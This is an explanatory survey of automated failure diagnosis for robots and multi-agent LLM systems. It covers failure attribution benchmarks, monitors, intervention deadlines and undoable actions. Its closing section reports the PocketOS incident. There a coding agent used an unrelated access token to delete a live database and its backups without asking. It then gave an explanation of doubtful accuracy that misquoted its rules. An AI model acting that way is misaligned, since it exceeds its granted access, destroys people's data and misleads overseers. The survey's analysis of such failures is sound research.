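The annotators then rechecked every action on which GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with them, and accepted its judgement in most cases. Counting those cases as correct raises agreement above 90%. The original figures are safer to rely on, though, because the recheck could only raise the critic's score. Nobody rechecked the actions on which the critic and the annotators agreed, where both might have made the same mistake.

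Without the intent, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell to about 25%, mainly because it labelled most actions "unverifiable" rather than misdiagnosing them. The critic's standard prompt includes an instruction to treat an action as unverifiable if its intent is missing. If Du and colleagues left that instruction in place for this test, part of the drop comes from the prompt, not from a limit on what GPT-6 Astra can infer from the images.

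GPT-6 Astra labelled only 19 of the 264 failures as successes, even though it was grading its own actions and might have been too lenient. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled 75 of them as successes.

Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model, improved most. Du and colleagues fine-tuned it on 12,844 actions that GPT-6 Astra had labelled, and its accuracy on failure modes rose from 32.58% to 74.24%. It may have learned some of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes, but the test compares its answers with human labels, so the improvement is not just imitation. A lab with a large archive of recordings can now diagnose them at about a thirtieth of the price.

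The method is harder to apply to VLAs, which output movements without a stated purpose for each. It also doesn't check whether the stated intent is correct. If the task requires pressing key 3 but the policy's stated intent is to press key 7, and it does, the critic counts the action as a success, and the error has to be found by checking the plan.

### Fixed lists of causes

All of these systems sort failures into categories that researchers chose in advance, partly for convenience. Li and colleagues, for example, picked four types that current world models can reproduce reliably. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the seven failure modes in its training data and that real robots will fail in other ways.

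A single label can also oversimplify a failure. Many of GPT-6 Astra's disagreements with the annotators involved actions that failed in two ways at once, where the annotator named one failure and the model named the other. For example, a gripper might close too shallowly and tip the object over, which is both a grasp failure and an alignment failure.

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a model meant to explain failures without relying on a fixed list. ARMOR learns from many recordings labelled only as success or failure, which system logs can often supply, and a smaller number with explanations written by people. One part of the model classifies the outcome and another writes the explanation. ARMOR then takes both answers as input and tries again for several rounds, producing several candidates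 and keeping the one with the highest confidence.

On recordings from real warehouse robots, a model fine-tuned in the same way as AHA on the explained examples detected 52.3% of outcomes correctly, barely better than guessing. ARMOR detected 73.3% correctly, and its explanations had a fuzzy-match score of 0.503, compared with 0.278 for the AHA-style model. ARMOR did much better on simulated failures from FailGen, scoring 91.7% for detection and 0.718 for explanations. Open-ended answers therefore help, but real failures remain harder to explain than simulated ones. Choosing answers by confidence can also fail, because a model can be confident and wrong.

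### Contact that the camera misses

Many failures happen where the gripper touches the object, and the gripper often blocks the view. Du and colleagues tell their critic never to invent hidden forces or friction, and give it a separate label for grasps that clearly failed through contact that was not visible. How often the label applies depends heavily on the task and the cameras. It applied to 89% of the 54 grasp failures in DexJoCo, a test of dexterous manipulation, but to 1% of the 1,703 in the "generalization" part of another benchmark, RoboDojo.

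Simulated failures can hide this problem by adding visual clues that real failures may lack. FailGen creates a slip by releasing the gripper, so the fingers open before the object falls. A real object can also slide out of a closed gripper because the surface is smooth or the grip is weak. A model trained on the simulated slips may learn to look for opening fingers. Qi and colleagues suggest adding force and torque sensors, which could record some of what the camera misses.

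### Explanations and the policy's own reasons

Even a perfect view of the scene would not show why the policy chose an action. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. The policy may have misjudged the bowl's position, or it may have located the bowl correctly but closed too early. Both errors look the same on video, so a VLM that confidently picks one is guessing. Moving the gripper closer and trying again could correct either error, but an engineer who wants to retrain the policy needs to know which one occurred.

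Ahmed and colleagues look for the cause of a failure in the policy's internal activity. Their system, MIND, breaks this activity down into *features*, patterns of which only a few are active at a time. It gives a feature a name such as "gripper about to close" only if that description is true almost every time the feature is active, and then tests the name on new episodes. If the "gripper about to close" feature is active while the "gripper near bowl" feature is not, MIND reports that the policy chose to close the gripper too early.

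A feature could match an event without influencing the robot's behaviour. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues forced individual features to stay strongly active while the robot ran. In the policy OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movement features, raising the share of steps in which the robot moved in the direction the feature named from 0–25% to 92–100%. This test gives much stronger evidence of why the policy acts as it does than a description of the video, but it covers only features that the researchers could name.

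Some policies write out their reasoning before they act, but such probing may still be needed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that text can be trusted. It calls reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the policy chose its action, so text can be functional without being faithful.

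The researchers compared a driving policy before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded better driving. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave different reasoning and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers also checked which version planned a path closer to an expert driver's. If the reasoning determined the path, better reasoning should tend to come with a better path. The link was weak and inconclusive, and the later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

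This result does not prove that the policy ignored its written reasoning. A stricter test would edit the reasoning and check whether the action changes to match. If someone replaced "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful policy would turn right. Foutter and colleagues describe this test but consider it impractical as a training objective, so they train a second model to check whether the scene, the reasoning and the action are consistent. They acknowledge that a policy could pass every such check and still choose its actions by some process other than its written reasoning.

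An outside diagnoser such as AHA has even less information, since its only evidence is the robot's behaviour. Neither study tests such a diagnoser. Researchers could do so directly by using a method like MIND's to establish the internal causes of a set of failures, then measuring how often the diagnoser names the same causes from video alone.

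## Finding the step where a software agent went wrong

A software agent's mistake may leave no obvious sign until many steps later. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can keep going and finish with a wrong answer. The record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about a word long), and Huo and colleagues note that most of it is irrelevant to any given failure.

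*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that had to find which region sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024 and wrongly answered "North". The mistake occurred at step 2, when the web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but it became apparent only from the evidence at step 11. A small language model that read the record incorrectly identified an execution error at step 6, encountered by the coding agent, as the cause.

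Later steps can also look worse than the mistake that caused them. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this "downstream contamination" in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and then makes recovery attempts that also go wrong. A diagnoser that picks the most suspicious step will tend to pick one of those attempts.

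Most of the research is on *multi-agent systems*, in which several language models with different roles, such as planning, browsing and coding, pass messages to each other. Diagnosing a failure therefore means finding which agent caused it and at which step, a task known as failure attribution.

### The decisive step

Most later work uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

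Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

The *decisive step* in a failed run is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would turn the failure into success. The agent that made that mistake is the responsible agent.

*Step accuracy* is the share of failed runs in which a diagnoser names the exact decisive step, and *agent accuracy* is the share in which it names the responsible agent. Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times in a run, so a diagnoser can name the right agent but the wrong step.

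### The Who&When benchmark

To measure both, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the runs come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and these have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive steps. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

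The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same steps in three ways:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model judges each step in order and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A 64-step run takes six such decisions.

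The table gives the results when GPT-4o did not have the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent accuracy, short runs | Agent accuracy, long runs | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

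On short runs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step. Giving them the correct answer helped somewhat. Averaged over both conditions and both kinds of run, the all-at-once method was best at identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and the step-by-step method was best at identifying the step, with 14.2%.

Reading the whole record at once helps a model judge which agent was at fault, but models struggle to pick out one detail in a long text. Going step by step focuses the model on one action at a time, but it has to judge each action before seeing the consequences. On the long runs, Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined the two methods by having the model read everything to choose an agent and then check only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the record once. On the longest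 runs, of 93 to 130 steps, the three basic methods found almost no decisive steps.

The diagnoses were more useful taken together. Across all the long runs, each of the three methods attributed failures to the web-browsing agent most often, as did the experts. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though most of the individual diagnoses were wrong about the step.

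### Labels from replayed runs

Expert labelling is too slow to produce much training data. In AgenTracer, Zhang, Wang and colleagues automate it by putting the definition into practice. For each failed run, their pipeline works as follows:

1. An analyser model (DeepSeek-R1) receives the record, any error messages and the correct solution.
2. Starting at the first step, the analyser proposes a small correction to that step's action, without giving away the whole solution.
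3. The agents continue from the corrected action to a new ending.
4. If the new run succeeds, the pipeline labels that step as decisive and stops. If not, it moves on to the next step.

The pipeline also turns successful runs into failed ones, much as FailGen does for robots. It corrupts one action and lets the agents continue. If the run then fails, the pipeline labels the corrupted step as the source of the failure.

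Together the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 0.5 · exp(−(t̂ − t\*)² / 2) + 0.5 · a

Here t̂ is the step the model predicts, t\* is the labelled step, and a is 1 if the model predicts the right agent and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores 0. An answer with the right agent that is one step off scores 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 = 0.80. If it is three steps off, it scores barely more than the 0.5 for the agent. This partial credit gives the model a training signal before it can find the exact step.

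On Who&When, without the correct answers, training raised step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on short runs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model without this training, scored 38.8% and 19.0%.

### Tracing how an error spreads

AgenTracer's model reads the record as a flat list of steps. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, first work out which steps depend on which. Their method, DeFA (October 2026), needs no training and no replay. It uses a general language model throughout:

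1. *Link requests to responses.* The model works out the system's message conventions, and a fixed program uses them to pair each tool request with its result and each assignment with the work that followed.
2. *Divide long records.* DeFA splits the record into segments. When the model analyses one segment, it sees that segment in full and summaries of the others.
3. *Link information to its uses.* The model notes where a step relies on earlier content, such as a calculation that uses a retrieved number. Together with the links from the first stage, this gives a graph of dependencies.
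4. *List suspects.* The model looks for steps that may conflict with the task's requirements.
5. *Trace each suspect.* The model follows the links back to the suspect's sources and forward to its effects, noting whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the error. The result is a second graph, of how the failure spread.
6. *Choose.* For each plausible culprit, the model judges whether a correct action was possible at that point and whether it would have led to success.

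In one Who&When task, agents must count the films that appear in both of two top-ten rankings. At step 12, the web-browsing agent retrieves a table containing one ranking. At step 16, another agent, the assistant, compares the two rankings. The output at step 19 is five, but the correct answer is six.

DeFA links the steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table retrieved at step 12 correctly lists *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but at step 16 the assistant leaves out *Demon Slayer* and counts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. Step 19 only repeats the wrong result. DeFA places the fault at step 16, as the human annotators did.

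With GLM-5.2 as its underlying model, DeFA reached 52.7% step accuracy and 72.3% agent accuracy on Who&When. When Deng and colleagues removed the second graph's links from the final stage but kept the same suspects, step accuracy fell to 40.2%. The links therefore help DeFA choose among suspects as well as find them. In about 17% of runs, DeFA omits the annotated step from its suspects, so the final stage cannot find it.

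DeFA's advantage is smaller when near misses count, so it may be smaller in practice than in exact step accuracy. GLM-5.2, reading the whole record at once, found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs, but came within one step in 46.7% and within three steps in 68.5%. DeFA came within one step in 57.1% and within three steps in 71.7%. DeFA therefore helps less when an engineer will read the surrounding steps anyway than it would with an automatic repair that edits a single step.

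### Scores in late 2026

Several other papers from October 2026 report results on Who&When. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a language model's internal activity to rank the steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also use internal activity, but they need labelled steps only to choose the method's settings. They give each step a suspicion score, then add a share of the scores of later steps that drew on it, so that an error's visible consequences raise the score of the step where it began. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts several commercial models.

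| Method | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer (2025) | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |

Better general models account for much of the progress since 2025. With prompting alone, GPT-5.6 Terra scored about 47% over both kinds of run, not far below DeFA's 52.7%. The papers' results do not all come from the same runs, so small differences mean little. The prompted models' percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, in which Opus 4.8 was right on one more run than Opus 5.

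The faulty step is still hard to find in long records. DeFA's step accuracy was 17.2% on Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, and newer benchmarks have longer runs. LongRCA contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works back from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and recurring values. The model then reads only the linked steps in detail, with a brief overview of the rest. On Who&When and LongRCA, this was slightly more accurate than the best alternative and used 66–90% fewer tokens.

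Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When whose creators inserted the errors deliberately. DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 of its text runs. ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. But Jin and colleagues also report that a random guess finds the right step in 25.7% of these runs, compared with 5.8% of the long Who&When runs, so the high scores partly reflect an easier search.

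### Information that models do not report

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information or because they do not use it. They studied seven small open models, of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They recorded that activity at the end of each step and trained the probe on labelled runs to separate the decisive step from the rest. On a new run, the step with the highest score was the probe's prediction.

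The probes did much better than the models' own answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompting method found 14.3% of decisive steps in short runs and the probe found 47.6%. In long runs, they found 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap with a method called *grafting*. In a language model, components called attention heads control which parts of the text influence the next word. They used labelled runs to find heads that concentrate on the decisive step, and other heads that strongly influence which step number the model outputs. On a new run, they chose a step by a vote across the first group, then adjusted the second group to favour that step in the model's output. The Qwen model's step accuracy on short runs rose to 30.2%, about twice its best score from prompting but still well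 below the probe's.

The experiment does not fully support the name given to the gap. The probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not, so some of the probe's advantage may come from regularities in the benchmark, such as where errors tend to occur. Jin and colleagues found that activity in a model's last layer barely distinguishes the decisive step until they train another network on that activity. It is also unclear whether large models have the same gap, since GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 5 already answer about as well on short runs as the best of these probes.

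### Whether a single decisive step exists

The Who&When scores assume that each failed run has one correct answer. Kim and colleagues tested that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026). Three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. For each marked step, they also explained why and wrote down what the agent should have done.

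All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and only one expert marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between experts, where one marked a step and another did not, reached about 60%. In and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first will fault an early decision to write code, while another will accept that decision and look for the error in a later step.

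These figures probably overstate the problem for Who&When. The experts in the study by In and colleagues could mark as many steps as they liked, and two people can disagree about minor errors while agreeing on the decisive one. But the Who&When annotators were also unsure of many labels, and the final dataset keeps only the answer they settled on.

In and colleagues replace the single answer with a ranking of steps by how many experts marked them. They run a model three times, rank steps by how many of its answers marked them, and compare the two rankings on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short agent runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining different models usually worked better than running one model repeatedly.

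They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at this task than they are. That is plausible for short runs. On long runs, a score of 0.44 still means that many important steps are missing or ranked too low, so the task remains hard even with fairer scoring. Other researchers have taken a simpler approach and store several accepted answers for each run. *RecordRoute* (2026), for instance, counts a diagnosis as correct if it matches any accepted step and any accepted agent and names the right type of error.

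### Why the definition is hard to apply

One could try to resolve these disagreements by applying the formal definition directly, correcting a step and running the agents again to see what happens. In practice, the result depends heavily on how one does this.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a system solves a task 30% of the time, and that restarting it from any early step gives it the same 30% chance, whatever the correction. A search that replays each step once, starting from the first, would label one of the first three steps as the mistake in about 66% of runs (1 − 0.7³), even if the real mistake came at step 20. AgenTracer's published procedure replays each step once, so some of its labels may be due to chance. Repeating the replays with and without the correction would show whether the correction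 makes success more likely, but would take several times as much computation.

Changing any one of several steps may also rescue the same run. In the film example, the final step could have included a check of the count against the table. The web-browsing agent could also have returned only the top ten films, which might have kept the assistant from making its mistake. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that can be replaced to make the run succeed. Read literally, that definition could pick out step 12, where nothing went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this by considering only mistakes, but then someone has to decide what counts as a mistake, and In and colleagues' experts disagreed about that.

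Researchers also differ on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct too. Fixing a harmless early error could then appear to prevent a failure that a later error caused. Jin and colleagues instead have the original system continue from the corrected step. But a system that is likely to make another mistake may then fail even after a perfect correction, so the run would have no decisive step.

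Replay also takes a lot of computation. An average LongRCA run has 156 steps, so testing every step could take more than 12,000 new steps if each replay continues to the end. Zhu and colleagues reduce the search by sampling the same task until the system succeeds, then testing corrections where the failed run departs from the successful one. If the system doesn't succeed within a set number of attempts, they drop the task, so the method doesn't help with tasks the system can't complete.

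Some runs cannot be replayed because websites have changed or the agent has already sent an email or altered a customer's record. Such actions are one reason to check tool calls before they are carried out. Huo and colleagues add that current testing tools give developers little support for reproducing a run, which requires controlling or recording every source of randomness. Coding exercises and mathematics problems, which make up much of AgenTracer's training data, are much easier to restart. When an agent works in a live business system, the diagnoser usually has to judge from the record alone what a different action would have led to.

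## Why a diagnosis comes too late for the failure it describes

Even a perfect diagnosis can avert a failure only if it arrives while there is still time to act. Let t_fail be the moment of failure, such as the moment an object falls. Let t_stop be the latest intervention time, the last moment at which stopping or changing the action would still avert that failure. To avert it, a system must satisfy

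t_evidence + d_judge + d_react ≤ t_stop

Here t_evidence is when evidence of trouble appears, d_judge is how long the system takes to judge that evidence, and d_react is the delay before a new command reaches the robot. Braking time has no separate term because t_stop already allows for it.

A post-hoc diagnoser takes its evidence from the failure itself, so its t_evidence is at least t_fail. But t_fail comes after t_stop, because a moving arm cannot change course instantly. Therefore

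t_evidence ≥ t_fail > t_stop

and the condition fails even if judging and reacting take no time at all.

Suppose a box carried by a robot will fall at 0.9 seconds unless the robot stops by 0.6 seconds. A monitor that detects the box starting to slide at 0.4 seconds leaves 0.2 seconds to assess the slide and react. A diagnosis that begins when the box falls starts 0.3 seconds too late to prevent it.

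A faster or more accurate diagnoser does not solve this problem. Even an instant correction would come after the failure, and accuracy does not appear in the inequality.

The argument is only about when a system uses a model. The same VLM might meet the deadline as a runtime monitor if it detected early signs of trouble while the robot was still moving. In this narrow sense, Pappa and colleagues' claim is true almost by definition, but experiments are needed to find out how early the deadline comes and whether the failure being diagnosed is the one that matters most.

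### Measuring t_stop

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) measured t_stop for a fast industrial task. A robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at the arm's maximum joint speed. Only friction holds the object in place, so a rapid change of direction can throw it off. A run fails if the object falls off and succeeds if it stays on the tray, even if it shifts.

For each failed run, the researchers find t_stop by binary search:

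1. They identify t_fail. In simulation, this is when the object's centre of mass drops below the tray's.
2. They replay the run with an emergency stop halfway between the start and t_fail.
3. If the object stays on the tray, they try a later stop, at three quarters of t_fail. If it falls, they try an earlier one.
4. They keep halving the interval until a stop at one time step saves the object and a stop at the next does not. The last step that saves it is t_stop.

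On the real robot, people have to repeat the motion and reset the object for every test, so labeling takes a lot of work. The search also assumes that if a stop at one moment saves the object, any earlier stop would too. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because an emergency stop is itself a sudden change of speed.

The two times define a risk label for training. The label is 0.5 at t_stop and 1.0 at t_fail, and follows a smooth curve before and between those times. A neural network, also called PREFAIL, learns to predict this risk from the last five time steps. Its inputs are video from two cameras, the object's movement relative to the tray, the arm's position and speed, and its own recent risk estimates. It raises an alarm when the predicted risk reaches 0.5.

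Only the curve's values at t_stop and t_fail are based on measurements, but the rest of the curve helps the network learn that risk is building. Replacing it with a sudden step reduced precision (the share of alarms that were correct) from 0.995 to 0.314.

Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm as correct only if the run would have failed and the alarm comes before t_stop. They count a later alarm as a false positive, even though the failure is real, because stopping the robot then no longer saves the object. A system that recognised every fall at the instant it happened would therefore have a precision of zero.

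An alarm can also come too early. A system that stopped every robot at the start would never drop anything, but it would never deliver anything either. The researchers therefore measure a timeliness ratio:

η = t_alarm / t_stop

An alarm exactly at the deadline scores 1.0, and one halfway there scores 0.5.

The data consist of 5,775 simulated runs, most of them with everyday objects, and 254 real runs with five kinds of box, two of which have contents that shift. The table compares the smallest version of PREFAIL with ten variants of Fail-Detect, which looks for observations unlike those in successful runs.

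| Method | Data | Precision | Recall | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREFAIL | Simulated | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.933 |
| Fail-Detect variants | Simulated | 0.369–0.389 | 1.000 | 0.082–0.267 |
| PREFAIL | Real | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.932 |
| Fail-Detect variants | Real | 0.478–0.507 | 1.000 | 0.195–0.303 |

Recall is the share of failures that a system catches. Fail-Detect's recall was perfect only because it flagged every run as a failure, usually early on. It is a weak baseline for this task because fast motion looks unusual even when nothing is wrong. The comparison also favours PREFAIL because it was trained on labelled failures. PREFAIL's own scores are stronger evidence than the comparison, and they show that signs of a fall in this task usually appear early enough to act on.

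The most useful warning sign is the object starting to move relative to the tray. Without that input, the precision of the largest version of PREFAIL fell from 0.995 to 0.812, and its recall fell from 0.995 to 0.816. A post-hoc diagnoser could find the same movement in the recording, but only after the object had fallen.

Shangguan and colleagues also used the risk estimate to control a real robot's speed. The robot moves at full speed when the risk is zero and slows in proportion as the risk rises, reaching its minimum speed at a risk of 0.5. In one run without speed control, which should have taken 1.2 seconds, the object fell at about 0.86 seconds. With speed control, the robot predicted the fall and slowed in time to prevent it, finishing in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly throughout would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

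### Different responses, different deadlines

PREFAIL's t_stop is the deadline for an emergency stop. Using a simulator, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found in *RESCUE* that a different response would have a different deadline. They saved the complete state of the robot and its policy at regular intervals, then restarted several times from each saved state. For each failed run, they looked for the last state from which the robot still had an estimated 50% chance of completing the task, which is a deadline for saving the task rather than for averting a particular fall.

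They did this for 66 failed runs of the policy OpenVLA-OFT. When the policy carried on with small random variations in its movements, only 14 of the runs contained any state that met the standard. When the robot could also use a fixed recovery script, the number rose to 34. The script makes the robot pause, lower and open its gripper if necessary, and back away before the policy resumes. In the 13 runs that had a deadline under both responses, the script typically moved the deadline 40 steps later, in runs of at most 220 steps.

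The script did not help every policy. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures met the standard with either response, and the median deadline was earlier with the script, at step 70 instead of 90. One possible reason is that the script uses 20 to 30 steps of the time limit.

### Diagnosing a small failure before a large one

One reply to the timing argument is that failures often come in sequence. An object slips in the gripper, then falls, and then the whole task fails. A diagnosis of the slip comes too late for the slip but may be in time for the fall. The condition becomes

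t_slip + d_judge + d_react ≤ t_stop for the fall

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a diagnosis comes too late with a robot that commits to chunks of 50 actions, each action lasting a tenth of a second. CheckVLA is a runtime monitor that compares what the cameras show with what a world model predicted.

| Action | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 s | The object slips inside the gripper |
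| 20 | 2.0 s | CheckVLA raises an alarm |
| 23 | 2.3 s | The robot begins a corrected set of actions |
| 50 | 5.0 s | Without CheckVLA, the policy would first receive new images here |

In an illustrative case, gathering and judging the evidence takes 0.5 seconds, and reacting takes another 0.3 seconds. Speed matters again when a second failure lies ahead, because the reaction must come before that failure to prevent it.

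CheckVLA tested in simulation how much reacting slowly reduces the chance of recovery. When the alarm came at the same moment, waiting for the current chunk of actions to end turned failure into success in 7.4% of cases. Simply rewriting the remaining actions did so in 13.2%, and CheckVLA's own method, which keeps part of the old plan as a guide, did so in 16.9%.

A VLM that takes 7 seconds to answer would be too late to prevent a fall that is one second away, but it might still save a household task with several minutes left. Diagnosing an early failure can therefore keep the task from failing in the same attempt, and it can also prevent a later failure.

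The warning also has to come early enough. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues let OpenVLA-OFT continue on its own, in runs where the object dropped, the last state it could recover from came a median of 34 steps before the drop. Even an instant diagnosis of the drop would be too late in such runs, unless the robot had a better response than continuing.

### Actions that can be undone

Another reply is that undo and backups can leave time for a useful diagnosis after the error. If an agent deletes a file and a copy survives, a diagnosis an hour later may still come in time to restore it. This works better for software agents than for robots, and better for some actions than others.

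Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide agents' actions into four classes:

| Class | Possible remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None needed, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A further action that makes the result acceptable, at some cost | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
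| Irreversible | None at an acceptable cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

The scheme was meant for users who change their instructions while an agent is working, but it applies equally to mistakes. Although an agent can always discard its own faulty reasoning, it may be unable to undo what it has done to the outside world, even with a better planner or a more capable language model.

Even a reversible action may not stay reversible for long. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

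- A complete record of that state exists.
- The agent, or whoever is acting, already has the authority to write it back.
- No outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

A log that explains the error perfectly may meet only the first condition. The third becomes harder to meet the longer a diagnosis takes.

Waghmare and Sufi also found that returning a system to its state before an agent's mistake can erase work that someone else has done since. Restoring the saved copy of a file removed the mistake, but it also erased the other person's later changes in every test. Merging the two versions kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created by mistake also erased a row that someone had added since.

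The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat content sent to outsiders as irreversible because no correction can make the recipients forget it. Which view is right depends on the content, since a correction may be enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked password.

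Many of the tools that agents use take irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and judged that 333 change nothing. They labelled 115 of the other 203 (57%) as irreversible. These labels are a rough draft. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved towards harder to undo, and six moved the other way.

Some agent systems prepare to undo their actions before a failure occurs. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions so that a dedicated undo agent can reverse them. SagaLLM works out a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, and runs those actions in reverse order if the workflow fails. Such precautions are rare in the literature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

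Robots have fewer ways to undo an action. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) models five kinds of physical irreversibility:

- an object falls off a table and out of reach
- excessive force or speed burns out a motor
- an item drops into a gap that neither of two arms can reach
- loose material scatters too widely
- the robot seals a container before putting in what belongs there

A robot can sometimes pick up what it dropped, but the attempt may fail, and even a successful recovery does not return the world to its earlier state the way restoring a file can.

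### The PocketOS deletion

An incident on April 24, 2026 shows how much the deadline depends on whether an action can be undone. A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, in about nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups,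 without asking for confirmation.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether other environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. It added that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution.

This diagnosis is specific and plausible, and it includes a correction, but it may not give the real reason for the agent's choice. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that an AI system generates such a statement from patterns in its training data and the conversation, not from a true understanding of what it did. The agent also claimed to have broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covers only commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code.

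Whether or not the explanation was true, it did not bring back the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. The deletion was hard to reverse but not irreversible, since Railway did eventually recover the data, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

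Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes. But according to Abdelwahab, a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately, with no way for the user to undo it, while a user who deleted the same volume through the website had 48 hours to reverse it. For the agent's command, t_stop was the moment before Railway's system executed it, so an alert within ten minutes still came too late.

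Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, extends the 48-hour window to the programming interface. If that rule had been in force on April 24, Crane's alert would have come with almost two days left in the window, enough time for even a very slow diagnosis.

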